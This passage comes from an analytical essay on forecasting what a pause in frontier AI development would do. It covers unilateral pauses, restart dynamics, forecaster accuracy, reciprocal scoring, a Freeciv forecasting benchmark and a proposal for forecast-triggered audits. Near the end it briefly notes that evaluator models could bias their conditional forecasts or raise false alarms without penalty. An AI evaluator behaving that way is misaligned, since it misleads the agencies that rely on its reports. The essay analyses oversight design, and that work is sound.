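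The example assumes that research stays equally productive, but a pause might prevent that because researchers would be studying the same generation of models throughout. If the dangerous behaviour of superintelligent systems has no counterpart in those models, researchers will run out of useful things to learn, and the later years of a long pause will add little. Amodei's comparison with bacteria could then apply to the models of 2026 as well.

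Before any pause, forecasters can judge how much it would help by checking whether safety methods developed on one generation of models work on the next with little change. They should expect more from a pause if the methods carry over, and less if each generation needs new ones, because work done on existing models during the pause would then be out of date when development resumed.

### One company stopping alone

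The sharpest argument in late 2026 was about what happens when one developer stops and its rivals do not. Alexander, the blogger whose ideas on conditional forecasts appear above, argued against a position he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him describing it as the view that safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, and that their employees should resign.

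Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, according to a reply to critics quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). But he thinks the first will probably not happen, and wants to preserve a fallback he calls Plan C, a label he uses more loosely than *AI 2040* does. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) describes the fallback. Safety-minded companies race to widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to a pause among themselves and devote all their effort to making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. A company that stops now would lose the lead that would have given it time for this safety work.

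Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues on economic grounds that if the leading AI companies paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Extra monitoring and delay are expensive, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in the next three years, which makes an immediate pause less urgent. Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says the sponsorship does not influence his views.

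Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander has chosen a weak version of a unilateral pause. In a better version, a leading company announces that it has stopped capabilities research, and resumes if others don't pause in response. It moves staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them. It can also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition, and adapt it later as others join. Irving doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause only if their rivals do, since they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about those rivals, which companies seldom do.

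Ambiguous evidence is also a problem for his own plan, because the company has to decide when its rivals have failed to follow, and those rivals have good reason to sound interested while they catch up. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a unilateral halt isn't credible without assurances and gives an advantage to the least responsible developers.

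Alexander and Irving would have to settle how likely rivals are to follow a company that stops first, and how much risk its lost lead would add if they don't. Suppose, for illustration, that a general pause would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and that a company that stops alone and then resumes would lose enough of its lead to add one point. Stopping first then reduces the expected risk if the chance that rivals follow is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the lost lead adds five points, the chance has to be above 20%. Irving's conditional version keeps the added risk low by keeping the trial short. Alexander's argument is strongest when the lead is small, because a few months could use it all up.

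The benefit of the lead is also uncertain. Vitalik objects that Plan C amounts to ordinary racing, since a company that believes it is the good one accelerates just as a reckless company would. If competitors reason the same way, the race speeds up and the careful company may never get the lead it planned to use. Mowshowitz grants that a mutual pause may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He still expects reasonable forms of unilateral pause to help on balance, even for Plan C, though he is unsure.

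Forecasters can observe what rivals do after one company slows down. Anthropic's delayed training run is a poor test, because a rival could reasonably see nothing to match. A clearer test would be a company that stopped all capabilities research for a month while outside evaluators verified that it had stopped. Forecasters should become more confident in Irving's plan if a direct competitor adopted a comparable limit within weeks, and less confident if competitors used the month to hire the company's staff and win its customers.

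### How development starts again

Critics of a pause disagree about whether AI progress would speed up or slump when it ends. Another commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* suggested that progress might partly catch up with its earlier trend, in the kind of burst that Finke warned about, which would shorten the critical period just before powerful AI. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) predicts a slump. wolajacy argues that AI advances in the short run because investors keep putting in more money, which they do only while there is momentum. Investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of little investment in which only the gradual improvement of chips would drive progress.

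The difference between these predictions is very large. Suppose dangerous AI needs 64 times as much computing power as developers have today, and that their computing power quadruples every year. Without a pause they get there in three years. Now suppose governments impose a two-year pause:

| What happens to investment | Computing power when the pause ends | Dangerous AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep buying chips at the old rate | 16 times today's | After 3 years, with no delay |
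| Investment collapses, and better chips alone double computing power every two years | 2 times today's | After 12 years, a delay of 9 |

The table leaves out better algorithms and assumes that developers can use new chips at once, so the true figures would be less extreme. In the first case, developers make three years' worth of progress in one year, and the pause helps only if researchers learned enough during it. In the second, a pause protects people from AI for much longer than its sponsors intended. wolajacy regards this longer delay as a disaster because of what humanity would lose, but it implies a lower risk of catastrophe by 2040 than most supporters of a pause would promise.

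An orderly restart lies between the two. Governments could raise a limit on training a little each year so that accumulated chips don't cause a sudden burst of training, which is close to what Lifland wants if negotiations fail. But governments would have to keep restraining companies after the ban officially ends, when the companies will be pushing hardest to make up for lost time. A country that fears a rival will get ahead may also not wait for the next scheduled increase.

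Orders for chips and data centres in the first months of a pause would be good evidence of whether to expect a burst or a slump. If construction continued, a forecaster should expect a burst and estimate that the pause reduces risk by less, unless the agreement also limited how quickly developers could use the new capacity. Cancelled orders and reduced lending would be evidence for a slump.

### Dangers that better AI might reduce

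Even a pause that worked as intended could leave people more exposed to attackers who use AI. In his November essay, Amodei writes that AI systems will probably be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. During a pause, defenders would keep their existing systems but would not get better ones. Trailing developers could meanwhile catch up to the limit, so attackers would gradually get models as good as the defenders'.

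Other threats would continue too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, weighs them against the benefit of waiting. In its example, the danger of deploying a superintelligent system falls by 10% for every year of delay, while everything else that could end humanity carries a risk of 0.1% a year. If a safe superintelligence would remove those other dangers, one more year of waiting is worthwhile as long as

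10% × (risk of deploying now) > 0.1%, approximately,

so people should wait until the risk of deploying has fallen to about 1%. Starting from 20%, that takes 29 years and leaves a total risk of 3.8%, most of it from other causes.

If the other dangers came to 1% a year, waiting would stop being worthwhile once the deployment risk fell to about 9%. That would take eight years, and the total risk would be about 16%. A long pause would lose much of its value, but a pause of a few years would still lower the risk. Starting from a 20% deployment risk, a pause of any length would be counterproductive only if the other dangers exceeded about 2.4% a year or safety improved much more slowly than 10% a year.

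The post adds that most decision makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A person who has a 1% chance of dying each year and hopes that superintelligence would save her has the same reason to stop waiting at 9%. Amodei's case for AI includes cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Those are serious reasons to dislike delay, but forecasts of catastrophe don't include deaths from ordinary disease.

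The 2026 panel's forecasts gave little sign that experts expect advanced AI to prevent many other catastrophes, so the stronger concern is that a pause would weaken defences against misused AI. A forecaster could estimate this effect by comparing defenders who have the newest models with attackers whose models are a year older. A pause would sacrifice real protection if defenders repair software weaknesses, or detect orders for dangerous biological materials, much faster than attackers can act, but it would sacrifice less if attackers stay ahead despite their older models.

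### A pause that never ends

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026), who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks that if people stopped developing AI, they would be unlikely to wait an extremely long time before restarting. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares those who worry about an extremely long pause to someone on fire who refuses to have the flames put out in case he can never get warm again, though she allows that she may be missing something. She also thinks that regulating AI too much would do far less harm than regulating it too little.

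wolajacy believes that a pause now would probably forfeit the best chance humanity will ever have to build superintelligence, and that never building it would be worse than a moderate existential risk. The argument about investment supports a long delay better than a permanent one. Even in the table's second case, dangerous AI arrives after 12 years, because chips keep improving, and every improvement makes it cheaper for someone to start again. For a slump to last forever, something else would have to keep people from trying.

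The main text of *AI pause will likely backfire* opposes a global pause even if governments could achieve one, because the institutions needed to enforce it would increase the risk of a permanent global tyranny. A body able to find every illegal training run would need access to data centres and chip factories everywhere, and as chips improved it would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. Officials with such powers might not want to give them up. Grace's comparison with the burning man does not rebut this argument, because the argument does not depend on anyone forgetting the benefits of AI.

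A forecast of deaths caused by AI would count neither a permanent ban nor a tyranny as a catastrophe. A forecaster might therefore expect a pause to cut AI risk from 20% to 10% but see no overall benefit, if she also thought the pause had a 10% chance of producing an equally bad tyranny. Her forecast would not show that she disagreed with a supporter of the pause unless the organiser asked about both outcomes. wolajacy's objection would apply even if a permanent ban left humanity free and alive, because it is based on the value of what superintelligence could provide.

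The terms of an agreement would give forecasters some early evidence about whether a pause would become permanent. An expiry date that members can extend only by a new vote makes permanence less likely, as does an inspectorate that loses its powers when the ban ends. Better evidence would come from what governments do when an early, limited restriction is due to expire. Forecasters should take the fear of a permanent pause less seriously if governments let the restriction lapse on time and dismantle its inspections, and more seriously if they repeatedly extend it without new evidence of danger, even if each extension is short.

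## How accurate forecasts about an untried pause can be

No government has halted frontier AI development, so nobody can score a forecast of what a halt would do. Researchers have instead scored people and AI models on questions with answers they could check, such as how fast AI would advance, or how a simulated history would have changed if one ruler had acted differently. These scores indicate how accurate pause forecasts are only to the extent that the questions are similar.

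### The record on AI progress

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 now have known answers, including four about AI's results on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
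| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results surprised the superforecasters more than the experts. If the outcomes were independent, the combined result would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on whether language models improved quickly, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and the ratio for a single surprise is about 2.5.

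Across all 38 questions, domain experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. On clean energy, the experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but this time they were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Someone who saw AI beat the forecasts and expected every technology to do the same would have been wrong about hydrogen.

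Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't beat the rule either. The rule doesn't help with forecasting a pause, because a pause deliberately breaks the trend.

People who expect rapid progress have forecast AI test results more accurately, though not everything else. By early 2025, 421 people, recruited mainly through the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, had forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from this above 10%. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

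| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
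| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey, so that forecast was less bold than it looks.)

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well, but they expected about half the revenue the companies achieved and three times as much public concern as there was. The error about public concern is the most relevant to a pause, because a forecaster who expects voters to become alarmed quickly will probably also expect governments to act sooner than they do. But this was only one question, and Epoch AI suspects many people picked a round number without much thought.

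The same survey included one set of questions about danger itself. OpenAI's safety framework rated the risk from its models in several areas, and respondents forecast whether the ratings would rise. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where many doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help. All three ratings rose. The forecasters underestimated a dangerous ability in the last case, since the ratings describe what a model could help someone do, not how many people would use it that way.

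In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI solved one within months. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 5% chance, one in twenty of them happen, so this miss alone proves little. It fits the earlier surprises, although some of the experts Alexander mentions deny that forecasters have any special difficulty with AI.

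### From progress to risk

Underrating progress leads to underrating risk only for someone who thinks that progress is dangerous. Take a forecaster who holds the LEAP experts' median views for 2050, a 5% risk with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress. If she gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress the rest, her overall estimate is

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%.

If recent results persuade her that rapid progress is 90% likely, her estimate of the risk rises to 4.6%. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% whether progress is rapid or slow can be just as wrong about progress but has no reason to change his estimate.

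The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on short-run questions with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so a link between accuracy on AI and views about AI risk could still exist, but four closely related results are too few to reveal it.

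The record is even less useful for judging forecasts about a pause. If the forecaster above thinks a pause would leave a 1% risk, her change of mind about progress raises the benefit she expects from 1 to 3.6 percentage points. But she assumed the 1%, and it can't be checked against the record. It depends on whether countries would obey the ban and how much safety researchers would learn from the extra time. Someone who predicted every benchmark score correctly in 2025 might be wrong about both.

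### Five per cent or one in 15 million

People also handle very small probabilities badly, which weakens forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found this when it surveyed several hundred members of the public alongside the 2022 tournament. Respondents first answered in percentages. The institute then showed them eight to ten unlikely events with known probabilities and asked them to answer again in odds. Karger gives both sets of medians in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris.

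| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The percentages had looked reasonable because they fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The new answers may be no better, because when the institute repeated the exercise without the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant "extremely unlikely" and picked the closest number available.

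Karger gives a public official's forecast as an example of the same problem. The *New York Times* asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and gave about 15%.

Examples of similar risks can also help people make estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. One case doesn't prove that examples improve estimates, but it shows how they can give people a sense of scale. Lightning is a useful comparison because deaths from lightning and stings are alike and both have a statistical record, but nobody has a comparable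 example for AI.

The response format greatly affects the estimated benefit of a pause. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a pause that halves a 2% risk of extinction saves 80 million lives in expectation, while one that halves a risk of 1 in 30 million saves about 130. The relative reduction is the same in both cases, which is a reason to trust people's ratios more than their percentage-point differences. But the ratio can't reflect any reduction a respondent expects if they pick the lowest number offered both with and without a pause.

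Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. In an early experiment, a few hundred people answered questions about rare events whose true frequency is known. The results suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others.

The wording of a question can bias forecasts even when the probability is not tiny. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints about the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part, partly because some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.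 Dietterich's objection applies to any question about a pause, since respondents must assume something they may think will never happen. Van Erven's objection is easier to meet, because an organiser can describe several routes to catastrophe and ask how much a pause would reduce the risk from each.

### Histories that researchers can run twice

In a simulation, researchers can change one decision, run events forward again and see what difference it made. This lets them score a causal forecast, which they can't do for a real pause. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, used this approach in a programme called FOCUS, which aimed to make analysts better at working out how events would have unfolded if someone had acted differently. Hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who had led the research that identified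 superforecasters, entered with some of those forecasters. Mellers told Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* that they checked their answers against simulated games.

The published results of these contests concern method more than accuracy. Widmer (2021) found that the best way to combine a small team's answers was to use several judgments from each member, which worked better than giving more weight to members who had performed well. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) mentions that superforecasters were surprisingly well calibrated when predicting outcomes in simulations of complex social systems. However, being well calibrated about outcomes doesn't guarantee accuracy about the effects of an intervention. For example, a forecaster can know how often wars break out in a game and still misjudge whether a treaty would prevent one.

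AI models did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test from around late 2025. Alexander reports that the models seemed partly to misunderstand what a conditional question was. The researchers he spoke to expect gradual improvement and are preparing a better test.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports pilot results from Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete over centuries. An AI model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts events up to turn 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities. The researchers then let the game run and score the forecasts. To test causal forecasting, they copy the saved game and change one thing, either turning a civilisation into a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. They tell the model about the change and score its new forecasts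 against the altered game.

Nine models all made better forecasts of the altered game when they knew about the change. Their average Brier scores fell by 0.013 to 0.062 (lower is better). This is encouraging because it means the models adjusted in the right direction on average.

A test of another model, Claude Opus 4.5, was less reassuring. It scored 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added an "if" clause that changed nothing, so the word "if" was evidently not a problem in itself. When the clause described a real change of government to a republic, the score worsened to 0.360, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question. Part of the increase may have occurred only because the altered game was harder to predict, but a government could not rely on forecasts that inaccurate.

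Forecasts were also less accurate further ahead, even without any intervention. The nine models averaged 0.205 on questions 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. At the two longer horizons, they would have done better by answering 50% every time. They also underestimated the chance of bad outcomes. In a related analysis, a model gave the treasury only a 10% chance of falling below a certain level. At the longest horizons, the treasury fell below that level about half the time.

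Freeciv may be easier to forecast than the real world in some ways, because its rules are fixed and its computer-controlled players follow simple programs. A real government might respond to a pause by hiding its research, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill in the game may not carry over to opponents who adapt. The pilot also leaves out the most important comparison for pause forecasts, between what tends to happen when a civilisation becomes a republic on its own and what happens when the researchers impose the change. They plan to make this comparison, but the pilot doesn't show how often AI models mistake one for the other.

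### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Outside a simulation, an organiser who wants to reward good causal forecasts has no outcome to score them against. Reciprocal scoring uses other forecasters' answers instead. The organiser divides people with good forecasting records into two groups that cannot communicate, and pays each person according to how close her answer is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to try hard to be accurate, her best prediction of their median is her own best estimate of the truth.

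Suppose forecasters are asked how likely a global catastrophe would be by 2060 under a ten-year treaty, and the five members of the other group answer 2%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 20%. The median is 4%. If the prize is $100 minus the square of the forecaster's distance from that median in percentage points, a forecaster who answers 5% earns $99 and one who answers 10% earns $64. The organiser can pay both immediately, without waiting until 2060 or knowing whether any government will sign the treaty.

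The first thing that reciprocal scoring rewards besides truth is common knowledge. Suppose a forecaster has seen unpublished evidence that safety research is going badly, so she believes the risk under the treaty is 8%, but she expects the other group to say 4%. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. If her own estimate is t and she expects the others' answer to be m, she minimises

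α(f − t)² + π(f − m)²,

so her best answer is

f = (αt + πm) / (α + π).

If the prize matters three times as much to her as telling the truth, she answers (8 + 3 × 4) / 4 = 5%. A larger prize would move her answer closer to 4%, so paying more for accuracy would make her less candid.

Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. A large team can therefore help find an article in an obscure language, but 50 outsiders may have no chance of finding confidential results inside an AI company. Those results may be among the best evidence about what a pause would achieve.

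Forecasters may also settle on an answer that takes no work. If everyone expects everyone else to submit the first figure a web search turns up, that figure wins the prize. Karger and colleagues show that a single forecaster who always works hard can prevent this, if the others know about her and they all expect careful work to lead to the same answer. The second condition is hard to meet for AI risk. After eight weeks of careful work in 2023, one group still put the risk at 0.12% and another at 20%.

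The choice of whose answers to predict can therefore determine the result. Karger told Rodriguez that someone who has to predict a random New Yorker's answer to a complex question might just say 50%. A participant in the 2022 tournament who knew each group's median for an AI catastrophe would have earned the most by answering 12% when predicting the experts and 2% when predicting the superforecasters, whatever she believed. The institute's main results come from a separate question about participants' own beliefs, with no payment for accuracy.

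On short-run questions, reciprocal scoring seems to work about as well as scoring against the outcome. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast quantities such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices about four weeks ahead. Some could win a prize for accuracy, some for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group. On a broader measure that included people's stated uncertainty, the group rewarded for matching superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy. These questions were all less contentious than AI risk, and anyone could look up most of the relevant evidence.

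### Forecasts of Covid policies

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method to forecast the effects of real policies. Two teams of forecasters with excellent records estimated how many Americans would die of Covid in 2020, then re-estimated the number for each of 13 measures or combinations of measures, supposing it were imposed nationwide at once. They expected the biggest reduction, over 40,000 deaths, from a combination of compulsory masks, free masks for everyone and a three-week stay-at-home order.

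The teams ranked the measures in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for agreeing, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

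Later research, a rough check on the forecasts, supported the forecasters' view that banning large gatherings would achieve little and that masks would do more than closing schools. It found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the most effective single measure, though they had in mind a stricter order than most American ones. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 blog post, called the ranking "basically okay" but not very impressive, because a forecaster could have copied the conclusions of the best existing paper on the subject.

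The forecasters were much less accurate about the size of the epidemic. They expected 280,000 deaths in 2020, but about 379,000 people died. The error of 99,000 was more than twice the largest effect they expected from any policy. They forecast about 110,000 deaths for all of 2021, but the United States had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. Such errors in the baseline make the estimated number of lives saved unreliable, though the ranking of policies could still be right, since masks might be more effective than closing schools in a large or small epidemic.

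Forecasts about a pause may have the same strengths and weaknesses. Forecasters might correctly judge that a verified five-year halt would reduce risk more than a six-month one, but be wrong about how much risk either would remove. However, Covid was easier to forecast, because by August 2020 dozens of countries had tried some of these measures and epidemiologists understood how each was meant to slow the virus.

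*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for judgments of how much various measures would reduce existential risk. A pause could be one of those measures, but organisers would have to check that forecasters were not just repeating a well-known estimate.

### Regulation triggered by a forecast

Abaluck proposes giving AI models' forecasts legal force, whereas most forecasts about a pause are only advice. A public agency, or a body working for it, would run several evaluator models from different developers, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each evaluator would forecast the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a company's current and planned work continued. If the combined forecast passed a threshold, the company would have to pause frontier development while people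 audited it. The company could resume once the forecast risk of doing so had fallen and stayed down for a set period.

Abaluck leaves the choice of threshold to later research, but he gives a 10% chance of extinction within a year as a level that would clearly require immediate action. In September 2026, the four AI models on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard put the 12-month risk of a global catastrophe from AI, a less extreme event than extinction, at 0.01%, a thousandth of that level. The models had no access to company secrets, and evaluators that did might give very different answers. Still, a 10% threshold would probably have no effect until the danger was extreme, and a much lower one would require evaluators that are accurate about small probabilities.

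Checking that accuracy takes many resolved questions. Suppose an agency wants to know whether events that an evaluator puts at 10% happen 10% of the time and not 5%. With 200 independent questions that the evaluator puts at 10%, the agency would expect about 20 events if the evaluator is right and 10 if the true rate is 5%, which is just enough to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. Telling a rate from half that rate takes 2,000 questions at 1% and 20,000 at 0.1%. Questions about AI are seldom independent, so the real numbers would be higher.

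No agency could collect thousands of results on catastrophes, so Abaluck proposes testing evaluators on more frequent events. They could forecast release dates, unreleased models' benchmark scores, minor security failures, or how much a new model can speed up the training of an older one. He wants evidence that inside information makes their forecasts better than those of superforecasters and prediction markets. These tests are worth doing, because an evaluator that failed them should not have the power to shut down a company. But passing them would not be enough to justify that power, because accuracy on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament had no clear relationship with views about catastrophe.

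Abaluck wrote in June 2026 that the best models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and still behind superforecasters. He would use superforecasters' forecasts as a supplement until the models caught up. By November, Alexander reported that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees in *Not So Fast*. It says language models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. Even if Alexander is right, the proposal relies on conditional forecasts, for which the evidence of accuracy is much weaker.

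The condition could also bias the forecast. An evaluator has to assume that development continues, but under Abaluck's scheme development continues only if later forecasts stay below the threshold. An evaluator that takes this into account will treat the assumption as evidence that nothing alarming will turn up, and its forecast will be too low. The agency would have to tell the evaluator to assume that development continues whatever the evaluators find. It would also have to test whether the evaluator can follow that instruction, and the simulated games would be a good place to start.

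An accurate warning would still not show that a pause was the right response. Abaluck acknowledges that his forecasts can show that action is needed without showing which action to take. For example, an evaluator might correctly estimate a 12% risk of a biological disaster if a company carries on, but most of that risk might come from a model the public is already using. Pausing the next training run would then barely reduce the risk, while withdrawing the existing model might remove most of it. The agency would need a separate forecast for each option, including a pause.

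The forecasts that trigger a pause would be the hardest to score. If a company has to stop because of a 12% forecast and no disaster follows, the pause may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. An evaluator could therefore keep raising false alarms without hurting its score. The agency could partly correct this by having the evaluator predict, before an audit begins, what the human auditors will find, such as a hidden ability or a failed safeguard. The auditors could check those predictions within weeks, even during the pause.
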